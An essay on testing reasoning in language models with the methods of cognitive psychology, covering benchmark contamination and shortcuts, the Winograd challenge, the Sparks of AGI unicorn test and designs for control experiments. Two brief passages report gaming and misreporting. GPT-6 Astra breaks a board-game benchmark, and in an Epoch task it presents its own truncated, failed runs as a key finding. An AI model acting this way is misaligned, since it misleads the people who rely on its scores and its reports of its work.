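# Testing reasoning in large language models with the methods of cognitive psychology

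## What a benchmark score says about reasoning and what it leaves out

Cognitive psychology is the experimental study of how people perceive, remember, reason and understand. Its researchers usually study how someone reached an answer as well as whether it was right. They change one thing about a task, see how the answers change, and infer how the person reached them. In recent years some of them, along with computer scientists and philosophers, have applied the same methods to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

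A language model is a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections of adjustable strength. In training, it receives a passage with the last word missing and outputs a probability for each word that might come next. A second program then adjusts the strengths to make the real next word more likely. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes this process and the further training by which developers turn a text predictor into a system that can converse, write code or work through a maths problem. The user types a text, called the prompt, and the model writes a reply. Whether any of this amounts to reasoning is disputed. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that predicting the next word well requires an understanding of the world. Yann LeCun and Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained only on language would never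 come near human intelligence.

Ananya points out in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* that AI researchers have no agreed definition of machine intelligence or of the abilities that make it up. Rough definitions are enough here. Reasoning is drawing a conclusion that follows from the available information, or is at least well supported by it. Problem-solving is finding a way from a starting situation to a goal when nobody has supplied one. Comprehension is understanding what a text states and implies well enough to answer questions that its wording does not settle outright. An arithmetic word problem requires all three.

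Researchers can't observe an ability such as reasoning directly and can measure it only through performance on some task. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls such an ability a construct and gives the ability to do maths as an example. To measure it, the researcher picks a task, multiplying three-digit whole numbers, writes 1,000 items of the form "Calculate X * Y =", and uses a metric to reduce the model's outputs to a number. The usual metric is accuracy, the share of items answered correctly, so 870 right answers make 87%. Another is the mean error, the average distance between the output and the true product. Two models with 87% accuracy can have very different mean errors if one tends to miss by a single digit and the other by hundreds of thousands.

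A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring rule. Its result usually reaches the public as one average score.

### What benchmarks do well

Benchmarks cover many subjects. Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), for example, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including anatomy, geography and law. A computer can mark all of them, which makes the test cheap and keeps a marker's mood and opinions from affecting the score. Anyone can also give the same questions to newer models and compare the results.

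These strengths matter most for tracking progress. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without such steps. This trend would be hard to measure with psychological experiments, which tend to be small and which few people repeat on each new model.

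Scores are now so high that many benchmarks are nearly useless for ranking the best models. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a 2026 model, lists 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath problems, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system explores and solves unfamiliar environments, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure.

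The rising maths scores reflected more than skill at taking tests. In November 2026 Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Now that models can solve hard problems, the interesting question is what else one may infer about a model from its score.

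### From a high score to "reasons well"

When a model gets 90% on a benchmark with "reasoning" in its description, people usually assume that answering the items takes reasoning. They conclude that the model reasons and will do so about as well on problems outside the benchmark.

Psychologists would describe inferring reasoning ability from a benchmark score as moving from performance (what a system shows on a given test under given conditions) to competence (the ability it has). This inference can underestimate a model, which may know how to solve a problem but lose the mark because it wrote the answer in the wrong format. But critics of benchmarks have worried most about failures that make a model look better than it is.

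Contamination, the best known of these, is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A model trained on the answer may reproduce it. Benchmarks are posted on the open web, where developers also collect training text. Ananya notes that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 acknowledged portions of two benchmarks, BIG-bench and DROP, in the training data. Most developers disclose much less, so outsiders have to look for indirect signs. One such sign, described in The Yale Review, is that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training stopped, and much worse on later ones. The later problems could have been harder, but it would be an unlikely coincidence for difficulty to jump just when GPT-4's training stopped.

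A model can answer benchmark questions correctly without the general ability they are meant to test, even if its training data contains no exact copies of them. It can piece an answer together from similar questions and answers in that data, which Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of a lecture by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, lists this among the ways benchmark scores mislead.

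Contamination cannot explain every correct answer. A model could not have memorised a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, because none existed. Open problems are among the test items least likely to be contaminated, but they are a poor basis for a benchmark because nobody can write the answer key in advance.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Even a model that was not trained on the test items may use a shortcut, a feature of the items that yields right answers without the ability being tested. The Yale Review describes a 2018 case in which a neural network classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. It relied partly on whether the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions.

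The best-studied case in language is the Winograd Schema Challenge. Researchers proposed it in 2011, when several of them wanted a less subjective test of machine intelligence than the Turing test, which a machine passes by fooling a human judge in conversation. The items come in pairs of almost identical texts, each with an ambiguous pronoun. In a pair that Ananya quotes, a storm knocks a tree through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" removed in one version and repaired in the other. Changing that one word changes what "it" refers to, from the tree to the roof. The grammar is the same in both versions, so presumably only a system that knows something about storms, trees and roofs could get both right.

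This presumption was wrong. People write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, so a model that has learned those frequencies can choose "roof" whenever it sees "repaired", without using the information about the storm. A 2019 study found such associations in the items. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested how much they could help a model. They gave nonsensical versions of the sentences to RoBERTa, a language model that had in some cases scored more than 80% on the challenge. A person could only guess between the two options, which would yield 50%, but RoBERTa scored at least 60%.

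Suppose a model settles some fraction *s* of the items by association and guesses at random on the rest. Its expected accuracy is then *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. A score of 60%, ten points above chance, corresponds to an *s* of one fifth, and a score of 80% to three fifths. On this crude assumption, the associations that survived in the nonsense sentences account for about a third of RoBERTa's success beyond guessing. The other two thirds might come from common sense, or from further associations that Elazar and colleagues destroyed when they altered the sentences. The results fit either explanation. They prove that a model can beat chance on these items without common sense, but not that RoBERTa had none.

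In 2019, once the shortcuts had come to light, another group released a harder replacement, WinoGrande, with more than 43,000 sentences and an algorithm that filters out items with such associations. And RoBERTa is an old model that nobody would now use as a guide to what language models can do. But the flaw was in the items, and newer items have it too. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, took nineteen multiple-choice benchmarks of causal, moral, legal, spatial and other kinds of reasoning. On each they trained a classifier far too simple to reason, a weighted sum of features such as which words and word pairs the item contained. Because the benchmarks differ in their number of answer options, the team scored the classifiers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

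κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the observed accuracy and *P*ₑ is the accuracy expected from guessing. Perfect prediction gives 1 and guessing gives 0. RoBERTa's 60% on the nonsense sentences would come to 0.2. The word-counting classifiers scored fairly high on several benchmarks but near or below zero on others, so the problem is common but not universal.

Pacchiardi and colleagues tested whether language models use these cues by comparing the models' scores on items the classifier got right with their scores on items it got wrong. Some models did better on the items the classifier got right, as one would expect if they relied on the same words. But others showed little or no difference, even where the classifier performed well, and items with telltale words may also be easier for other reasons. The team calls its evidence inconclusive, which seems right.

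More capable models still take shortcuts, and their ability may help them find new ones. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break one of Epoch AI's board-game benchmarks. Stewart also announced that Epoch AI would start auditing benchmarks, including other people's. Later that month, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave the verdicts on eight more benchmarks in the same newsletter: one was "Verified", three were "Flawed", and four did not have enough information to judge.

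### What an average hides

An average score also doesn't show which items a model missed. If ten of 100 reasoning problems depend on understanding the word "unless", a model that fails only those ten scores 90%, and so does a model that makes ten unrelated mistakes. The score alone doesn't show that the first model would be a poor choice for reading contracts.

The same thing happens when an index averages over whole benchmarks. Lee broke the Epoch Capabilities Index down by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering, so which model is better depends on what it is used for.

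Accuracy also doesn't measure whether a model would give the same answer if the question were repeated or reworded. Mitchell complains that most benchmark reports never check this. They should, because one study of eleven models found that just changing the order of the answer options on tests such as MMLU could affect the results.

Even if a benchmark's items are new, it contains no shortcuts, and its makers publish every answer, its score might have little to do with reasoning in general. It would then lack what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test score reflects the construct and not something else. According to Mitchell, a benchmark of analogical reasoning has construct validity to the extent that a good score on it predicts good analogical reasoning elsewhere. Elazar raises this kind of objection to both Winograd tests, which are described as tests of common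 sense but test which noun a pronoun refers to. Common sense also includes dealing with other people and comparing quantities. Exams written for humans have another form of the problem when given to language models, because their makers could assume that no candidate had memorised a large part of the internet.

A benchmark has to run automatically, quickly and often, and Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that this confines benchmark makers to clean tasks with definite answers. Its example is GDPval, OpenAI's expensive and careful attempt to capture realistic work across the American economy. Models matched GDPval's human experts soon after its release, but AI's effect on the economy stayed muted. Developers also compete for the prestige of first place on the leaderboard. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, invokes Goodhart's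 law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. As developers pursue higher scores, the scores can become less accurate measures of the ability they were meant to test.

### High scores and real work

A model can lead a benchmark index and still fall short at real work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own daily work, including the two at the top of its index. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 points on the index, and *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra level with it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

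*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports on an October round with earlier models, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65%. The score is the share of items on a marking sheet that the work satisfied, and at 100% Epoch AI would be content to hand the task over. A model that scores 65% may not be two thirds of the way there, because the items it satisfied may be the easy ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other language models. It limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, a mistake that human evaluators have sometimes made too.

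The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended tasks that called for judgement. Benchmarks consist mostly of clearly defined tasks, so a record score on an index of benchmarks is weak evidence of how well a model handles open-ended ones. The range of tasks that models do well also changes over time. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

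These results also need some caution. The October round had only eleven tasks, all from one research organisation, and judging a graphic or a short article depends partly on the judges' taste, which benchmarks are meant to exclude. The choice of tasks also affects which model looks best. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 professional tasks in eleven fields from the research firm SemiAnalysis, although Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rate it poorly at software engineering. Its first place does not show that it is a better reasoner than Fable 5.2, its equal on Epoch AI's index. Two models can tie on an index and still perform differently on a particular set of tasks, and the tie does not show which of them will do better.

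Human judgement of finished work is not conclusive evidence against the models, either. The Remote Labor Index measures how often judges find a model's freelance project at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result has risen from 2.5% at launch to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. But like benchmarks, this kind of grading ranks results without explaining them. It leaves open whether the six models missed Epoch AI's standard through bad inferences, poor planning, or a misreading of what the graders wanted.

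### What an experiment adds

Clever Hans, a horse who became famous in Germany in 1904, tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof, told the time and identified composers. An official study that year concluded that his abilities were genuine, partly because he could perform with his trainer absent. He would have done very well on anything like a benchmark, and more questions of the same kind would only have produced more right answers.

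Mitchell describes how the psychologist Oscar Pfungst instead had people ask Hans questions they didn't know the answers to, and kept him from seeing the questioner's face. Hans failed under both changes, though neither should have mattered if he could do arithmetic. He had learned to read tiny changes in the questioner's expression that told him when to stop tapping. Pfungst could not suppress these changes in his own face, even though he knew about them.

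Psychologists call this a control condition, a version of the task that differs in one respect so that they can rule out a rival explanation. The skill lies in choosing a difference for which the explanations predict different results. Mitchell gives a second example. In 2007 a team of psychologists showed infants a puppet scene in which a circle with eyes tries to climb a hill. In one episode a triangle pushes it up, and in another a square pushes it down. Afterwards nearly all the infants reached for the helpful triangle, and the team concluded that babies prefer those who help. The team had also run controls, for instance to rule out a simple preference for upward motion. But in 2012 Scarf and colleagues noticed that the circle bounced when it reached the top and never bounced in the other episode. The babies might have just liked the bouncing, so Scarf and colleagues varied where it occurred.

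| When the circle bounces | Prediction if infants prefer helping | Prediction if infants prefer bouncing | What infants chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only when helped | Helper | Helper | Helper |
| Only when hindered | Helper | Hinderer | Hinderer |
| In both episodes | Helper | No preference | No preference |

The original experiment, in the top row, could not have distinguished between the two explanations however many infants took part, but those in the other two rows could. The nonsense sentences in the Winograd study worked in the same way. A model that uses common sense should score 50% on them, and one that relies on word association should score higher. Millière recommends this approach for language models in general, with new items that no model can have memorised, pairs of items that differ only slightly, and several tasks for the same ability.

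Control experiments don't guarantee a quick answer. Hamlin, who led the infant study, replied in 2015 that Scarf's version had made the circle's goal harder for infants to recognise. In 2024, seventeen years after the original study, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell argues that researchers evaluating AI, by contrast, rarely devise control experiments to test their own hypotheses or anyone else's.

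## The Sparks of AGI study and open-ended probing

The best-known attempt to go beyond benchmarks is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper about an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that fourteen Microsoft researchers published in March 2023. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for a system that can handle a broad range of problems, unlike a program that only plays chess. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 showed the first signs of AGI, based mostly on tasks they had made up themselves.

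Researchers at Microsoft, which had invested more than a billion dollars in OpenAI, got to use GPT-4 months before the public did. *Greetings, People Of Earth*, an episode of the radio programme This American Life that includes interviews with several of them, reports that they signed non-disclosure agreements and met every Friday to compare notes. Some started out as sceptics. The mathematician Ronen Eldan thought that language models bluffed, much as his wife, a psychologist, once did when a mathematics professor told the couple about his research. She replied with a technical phrase she had picked up from Eldan, which happened to fit, and the professor took her for a mathematician. To expose a bluff like this, one has to keep asking questions the bluffer can't have prepared for, and the team set out to test GPT-4 in roughly this way.

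### Why the team turned away from benchmarks

Sébastien Bubeck, who led the study, explained why it didn't rely on standard benchmarks in Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), in the month of GPT-4's release. One reason was contamination, the possibility that GPT-4 had been trained on the tests. BIG-bench's creators had hidden a code in the benchmark's files to reveal whether a model had trained on them, and GPT-4 could reproduce it. Most benchmarks were also too easy for GPT-4.

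Exams written for people had a different problem. GPT-4 passed mock interviews for software engineers and outscored every human user of the Amazon practice test. But interviewers can assume that a human candidate will remember one day's work the next, and GPT-4 had no long-term memory. Finally, many of the abilities that interested Bubeck involve tasks with no single right answer. A benchmark can compare a model's film review with a person's, but a review that differs from the person's may be better.

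Toloka, a company that evaluates language models, describes the paper's approach as closer to traditional psychology than to machine learning in its summary, *Is Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) on the brink of surpassing human intelligence?* The researchers invented new, difficult tasks and looked for flexible understanding in the replies. For example, they asked for a way to pile up a laptop, a bottle, a nail, a book and nine eggs so that nothing would fall. An older model suggested putting the eggs on top of the nail. GPT-4 suggested laying the book flat, arranging the eggs on it in three rows of three, and resting the laptop on the eggs.

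The team adopted psychology's practice of inventing new tasks but adopted its use of controls less fully, although their most famous demonstration did include some.

### The unicorn

Bubeck woke up one night wondering whether GPT-4 could draw. His version could only read and write text, so he asked it for a unicorn in TikZ, a language mathematicians use to code diagrams. GPT-4 wrote the code, and Bubeck ran it through a separate program, which produced a crude unicorn with an oval body, four rectangles for legs, and an oval head with a small yellow triangle on top.

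His colleague Ece Kamar suspected that GPT-4 had memorised a unicorn from somewhere, so the team deleted the code that drew the horn and turned the animal to face the other way. They gave the edited code to a new session of GPT-4, which had no record of the first drawing. Told that the code was for a unicorn and asked to add the missing horn, GPT-4 put it on the head.

Bubeck argues that GPT-4 must have worked out which shape was the head, decided where the horn should go and which way it should point, and changed the code to match. In *A test of artificial intelligence*, Eisenstein quotes him calling this "undeniable evidence" of reasoning.

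The edits deserve more credit than critics usually give them, because they follow the logic of a control condition. GPT-4 could not copy the horn from earlier in the conversation, since the session was new, and the horn's position in a memorised drawing would have been wrong, since the animal faced the other way. Kamar had proposed a rival explanation, and the team found a change under which the model should have failed if that explanation were correct, but it succeeded.

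Other explanations remain possible, though. Bubeck was sure that nobody had posted a TikZ unicorn online, but the researcher Margaret Mitchell (not the Melanie Mitchell of the NeurIPS lecture), cited in Roland's *sparks of agi dazzle computer scientists*, pointed out that the web has plenty of TikZ code for fantasy animals. A model could learn from such code that the head is usually a small oval above one end of a bigger oval, whichever way the animal faces. Labels in the code might also have marked the head, unless the team removed them when, as Kamar recalls, they stripped the code down. GPT-4 had also written the code itself, and a new session would probably have drawn a unicorn in a similar way, so this was about the most predictable drawing the team could have given it.

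Roland prefers a more modest conclusion than Bubeck's, that GPT-4 had learned to map the words for a mythical animal to code for the corresponding picture. He compares the repair to correcting a badly formed sentence. This view is hard to tell apart from Bubeck's. If the "mapping" lets a model find the head of any animal in any pose, the model will pass every drawing test that a model with a concept of a unicorn would pass. The two views predict different results only once somebody specifies which drawings the mapping should fail on.

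### What outsiders could not check

Melanie Mitchell told Eisenstein that the experiments were not reproducible, because it was unclear which version of GPT-4 the team had used or how OpenAI had trained it. The paper's central claim was that GPT-4's abilities, such as reasoning and creativity, showed that it had attained a form of general intelligence. The AI researcher Gary Marcus argued that nobody could test this claim without access to the training data. He also passed on a warning from the computer scientist Ernie Davis that OpenAI had begun to train on users' experiments. If so, a newly invented problem might be new to the model only the first time someone used it.

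The public could try the same tasks on the released GPT-4. But if that version had failed to restore the unicorn's horn, nobody could have known whether OpenAI had changed the model or the researchers had been lucky in their original test.

The team also invented the tasks, chose which results to report and judged the answers, and most of the tasks had no human comparison group. This is risky because people are easily impressed by fluent conversation. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum's chat program ELIZA imitated a psychoanalyst with simple keyword rules, and some users talked to it as though it were human. Roland adds that the study presents the unicorn example without defining the ability at issue, measuring how well GPT-4 did, or giving results for similar prompts.

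Some of this criticism is unfair to the paper as a whole. "Sparks of AGI" reports many failures, including arithmetic mistakes, an unsolved Sudoku and tunes without harmony. A single clean success is also enough to refute some claims, such as the claim that a model which has only processed text cannot place a missing part in a drawing. But it can't show how often the model succeeds or how it does so.

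Researchers also use exploration to find hypotheses worth testing. When the team asked GPT-4 how many prime numbers lie between 150 and 250, it answered 13. When they asked it to list the primes first and then count them, it got the right answer, 18. Only the instruction changed, which suggests the hypothesis that the model fails when it has to answer before writing down the steps. Reasoning models now write the steps first without being told.

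But a striking example can't also test the hypothesis it suggested. The team noticed the unicorn drawing because it worked so well, and might have paid less attention to one that failed. A fair test needs new items and a prediction made in advance.

Bubeck thought the least ambiguous test would be whether a model could produce new knowledge. In the podcast, he imagined a future GPT-5 proving the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, with a proof no human could follow. The 2026 proof by Claude and Levent Alpoge passes that test for current models, but it doesn't settle how GPT-4 found the unicorn's head.

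### The opposite verdict from the same method

In *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (August 2023), Arkoudas declared the model "utterly incapable of reasoning". His method was much like the Microsoft team's. He wrote most of his 21 problems from scratch, altered familiar ones to make them harder to recognise, and discussed the answers with GPT-4 at length. He focused on deduction, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. By his account, GPT-4 solved none of the problems.

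Some problems were very simple. In one, Mable had a heart rate of 75 at 9 AM, had a normal blood pressure at 7 PM, and died at 11 PM. Asked whether she was alive at noon, GPT-4 replied that it was impossible to say. It also counted 28 negation signs in a row of 27, which matters because an odd number of negations reverses a statement and an even number leaves it unchanged.

Arkoudas preferred dialogue to multiple choice because a model can choose the right option for a bad reason. Dialogue can also reveal contradictions that simply marking an answer wrong would miss, as it did with one of his logic problems. He asked GPT-4 for a case in which everything with property P also has property Q, yet some object has P but not Q, which is impossible. GPT-4 proposed the number −2, with "even" as P and "positive" as Q, while noting that even numbers needn't be positive. When pressed, it tried other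 cases and conceded that there might be none. Arkoudas then asked it to prove whether such a case exists, and it gave a supposed proof that one does.

Arkoudas expected critics to accuse him of cherry-picking. He replies that a buyer who finds a flat tyre on a car needn't be impressed by the other three. This reply works against the claim that GPT-4 was reliable enough for engineering or medicine. But he also claims to have refuted the weaker thesis that it reasoned as well as an average person. For this he would have needed to know how average people do on his problems, and he didn't test any. One of the 21 problems is a version of a card puzzle that fewer than a tenth of the students in the original study solved.

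The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because Bubeck and Arkoudas mean different things by "GPT-4 can reason". Bubeck means that it sometimes reasons, which one success can establish, while Arkoudas means that it reasons dependably, which a few bad failures can refute. Arkoudas grants the model "occasional flashes of analytical brilliance", and the Microsoft team reported elementary mistakes. Neither measured how often GPT-4 succeeded on a given kind of problem.

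The user owenversteeg started a thread on the forum Hacker News and reran several of the problems. GPT-4 got five right and then failed the card puzzle. Other readers saw it fail some of those same five, and one got a wrong product for a new pair of numbers. In the most useful test, a reader gave GPT-4 a reworded version of the negation problem in ten new sessions. It answered 24 once, 25 once, 26 five times, and 27, the correct answer, three times.

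Suppose that the true success rate *p* is 30%, and that an experimenter tries the problem *k* times in separate sessions. Then:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

P(at least one failure) = 1 − *p*ᵏ

If a model succeeds 30% of the time, an enthusiast who prints the best of three answers has about a 66% chance of showing a success, and a sceptic who prints the worst has about a 97% chance of showing a failure. They may both be reporting honestly what they saw. Ten runs are also too few to estimate the rate precisely, since three successes in ten are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%.

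A reader commenting on *LLMs can't reason?*, a linguist's favourable post on Language Log, recommended self-consistency, which means running the model repeatedly and taking the most common answer. On the negation problem this would have produced the wrong answer, 26, so GPT-4's errors there were not just random noise.

Arkoudas said that the errors he reported tended to recur, but he did not state which version of GPT-4 he had used, and OpenAI kept changing the one in ChatGPT. His paper therefore has the same reproducibility problem as the study it contradicts. His verdict is long out of date as a description of language models in general. His recommendation that models write their reasoning in a notation that a proof checker can verify has held up better. Lean now makes this possible for proofs that models write.

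### Cognitive psychology in name only

In *Mind Meets Machine*, Dhingra, SB and colleagues (2023) set out to assess GPT-4's cognitive psychology, but they tested it with four standard datasets. Their reported accuracies included 83.2% on CommonsenseQA, 91.2% on the language test SuperGLUE, and 100% on HANS.

HANS is close to a psychological experiment. It tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and its makers designed it to catch models that answer yes whenever the two sentences share the same words. "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor" but not from "The actor was paid by the judge". A model that only checks for shared words gets every item of the first kind right and every item of the second kind wrong. The older model BERT scored below 10% on the second kind.

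Dhingra and colleagues used only HANS items where the right answer is no, so a program that answered no to everything would also have scored 100%. They acknowledge that this may explain the perfect score and say that tests with mixed items were under way. Without items where the right answer is yes for comparison, HANS is an ordinary benchmark rather than an experiment.

"Sparks of AGI" reports that GPT-4 got 82% on prealgebra and 35% on geometry. The geometry problems may have been harder, or GPT-4 may have understood the geometry but misread the diagrams, which the dataset supplies as code. Giving it the same problems with the diagrams described in words would have helped to separate these explanations.

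### Turning the unicorn into an experiment

Drawing by code is still a popular informal test. *Unicorn Test*, by brsolo, gives many models the same unicorn prompt. brsolo calls it "not a good test", but says it is too silly for developers to game. Willison has asked sixteen models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. *Can LLMs Recreate Van Gogh's Starry Night Using Only SVG?* (van Gilst, 2025) found large improvements between 2022 and 2025. Newer models still have trouble revising their work. IBM's *Researchers gave AI models some colored pencils to copy the Mona Lisa* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and others kept making their copies worse when they revised them.

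These tests give the same task to different models, so they can't show how a model restores a missing part. Finding that out requires varying the task while keeping the model the same.

To test whether a model can work out from drawing code which shape is which and where a missing part belongs, a researcher could write code for twelve objects, such as a unicorn, a teapot, a snail and a windmill, and remove each of three parts in turn. The model would then have 36 drawings to repair. The code should come from people rather than the model, so that the drawings aren't in the model's own style. Some objects should be invented, such as a teapot with a wheel on its lid, because the model is unlikely to have seen code for them. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) uses similarly odd objects to test image generation.

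Each repair then comes in five versions. The table lists four explanations of how the model chooses which shape to attach the part to, and shows whether each predicts the right choice.

| Version of the code | Works out the layout | Reads labels such as "head" | Relies on the usual order of lines | Relies on the usual place on the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled, usual order, upright | Right | Right | Right | Right |
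| Labels removed | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Lines shuffled | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Drawing upside down | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| All three changes | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The Microsoft demonstration tested one object in roughly one version. The middle three rows each change a single thing, so a drop in performance on any of them suggests that the model relied on a particular cue. The last row tests for models that switch to another cue when one is removed. Shuffling the lines of TikZ code can change the picture because later shapes cover earlier ones, unless every shape is a bare outline.

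With ten new sessions for each version, the experiment produces 1,800 drawings. The repeats show how consistent the model is, but they don't add to the sample of objects, so ten good drawings of a unicorn don't show whether the model can draw a teapot.

Before looking at any results, the researcher should write down what counts as a correct repair. Someone should then turn the upside-down pictures upright, and two people should score all the pictures without knowing which version each came from. The set should include pictures in which a program attached the part to a randomly chosen shape, to show how often a random placement is scored as correct. Software could do the scoring more cheaply, but it may be less reliable for this experiment, which depends on individual images. In *TikZero* (2025), the best automatic score for such drawings had a rank correlation with human judgements of 0.911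 when comparing whole systems, but only 0.456 when comparing individual images. People should also attempt the repairs, working from the code alone as the model does.

Suppose the model makes 90% of the repairs in the plain version and 87% with all three changes. The three shortcuts in the table could not explain that result, and it would support Bubeck's inference much more strongly than the single unicorn example did. If the score instead fell to 30% with all three changes, and nearly as far when only the labels were missing, the model had mostly been finding the head by reading the word "head".

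## Choosing the ability to test and an experiment to test it

The drawing experiment tests only whether a model can work out from code which shape is which. Most claims about language models are much broader. To test the claim that a model can reason, a researcher first has to decide which kind of reasoning to look for, and what a model without it would do instead.

### Treating a model as a participant

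Psychologists have long turned broad questions about the mind into testable ones. *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) proposes using psychologists' methods on language models, with the model as the participant. Another approach, mechanistic interpretability, traces how the connections inside the network produce an output. That requires access that many developers don't give, whereas anyone who can prompt a model can run a behavioural experiment.

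Benchmark makers mostly want to compare and improve models, whereas Hagendorff and colleagues want to identify the constructs behind a model's behaviour, because a researcher who knows them can predict how the model will handle new tasks and where it will fail.

A year earlier, the psychologist Richard Shiffrin and Melanie Mitchell had expressed a similar hope in *Probing the psychology of AI models* (Shiffrin and Mitchell, 2023). They wrote that the approach could bring a "sea change" in how people evaluate AI if it led to a deep understanding of language models. They were commenting on *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2023), which reports a series of classic experiments on GPT-3, a predecessor of GPT-4. They called the study an admirable first step, but regretted that it did not explain why GPT-3 succeeded on some tasks and failed on others. They found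 this understandable, since psychologists have run such experiments on people for over a century and still have much to learn.

To help explain a model's behaviour, Hagendorff and colleagues recommend starting from a hypothesis of the form "if the model has construct X, it will show behaviour Y, and otherwise behaviour Z". The experiment needs controls to rule out other causes of Y. A model that does not show Y may still have X. Asking the model about itself cannot replace the experiment, because its answers to personality or morality questionnaires change with the wording of the prompt.

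### Narrowing "it can reason"

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a taxonomy of cognitive abilities that offers some narrower constructs. The taxonomy, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides reasoning into five kinds. Deductive reasoning draws conclusions that must be true if the premises are. Inductive reasoning generalises from cases, and abductive reasoning looks for the best explanation of some observations. The other two are analogical and mathematical reasoning. The taxonomy lists reasoning about cause and effect separately, as a kind of problem-solving.

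The claim that a model can reason about causes is still too broad to test, because the model could answer many questions about causes by recalling which things go together. Recall is less useful for imitating one part of causal reasoning, which is distinguishing between observing a change and making it happen. Binz and Schulz (2022) illustrate this with a barometer in the preprint of their study. Someone who sees the needle drop can infer that bad weather is coming, but someone who pushes the needle down by hand learns nothing about the weather.

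A model that distinguishes seeing from doing should predict rain when a barometer's needle drops by itself but not when somebody moves it, whereas a model that only associates low readings with rain should predict rain both times. The barometer example is too well known to use in the actual test, but a researcher can invent a system with the same structure. Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 such a test, with substances in wine casks.

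### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Researchers who want to describe a whole system need many such tests and a way to combine the results. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and suppressing habits. The other two, problem-solving and social cognition, draw on several of these.

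They set five requirements for tasks. Each task should target one ability. The items should be private, so that no model has trained on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. The tasks for a faculty should range from easy to hard for people, and should differ in format, because a model may do well or badly for reasons specific to one format.

Researchers then give the system the tasks, give the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and compare the results. This produces a cognitive profile, which has a separate score for each ability. Each score is a percentile, the share of the human sample that the system outperforms. If a system scores above the 50th percentile in nine abilities but at the 10th in memory, the profile shows a weakness that an average would hide.

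Percentiles show rank but not how far apart the scores are. Suppose 90 out of 100 people answer every item of an easy test correctly. A system that misses one item outperforms at most ten people, so it lands at or below the 10th percentile. On a harder test, the same percentile could mean that it got almost nothing right. A profile is much easier to interpret if it includes the raw scores.

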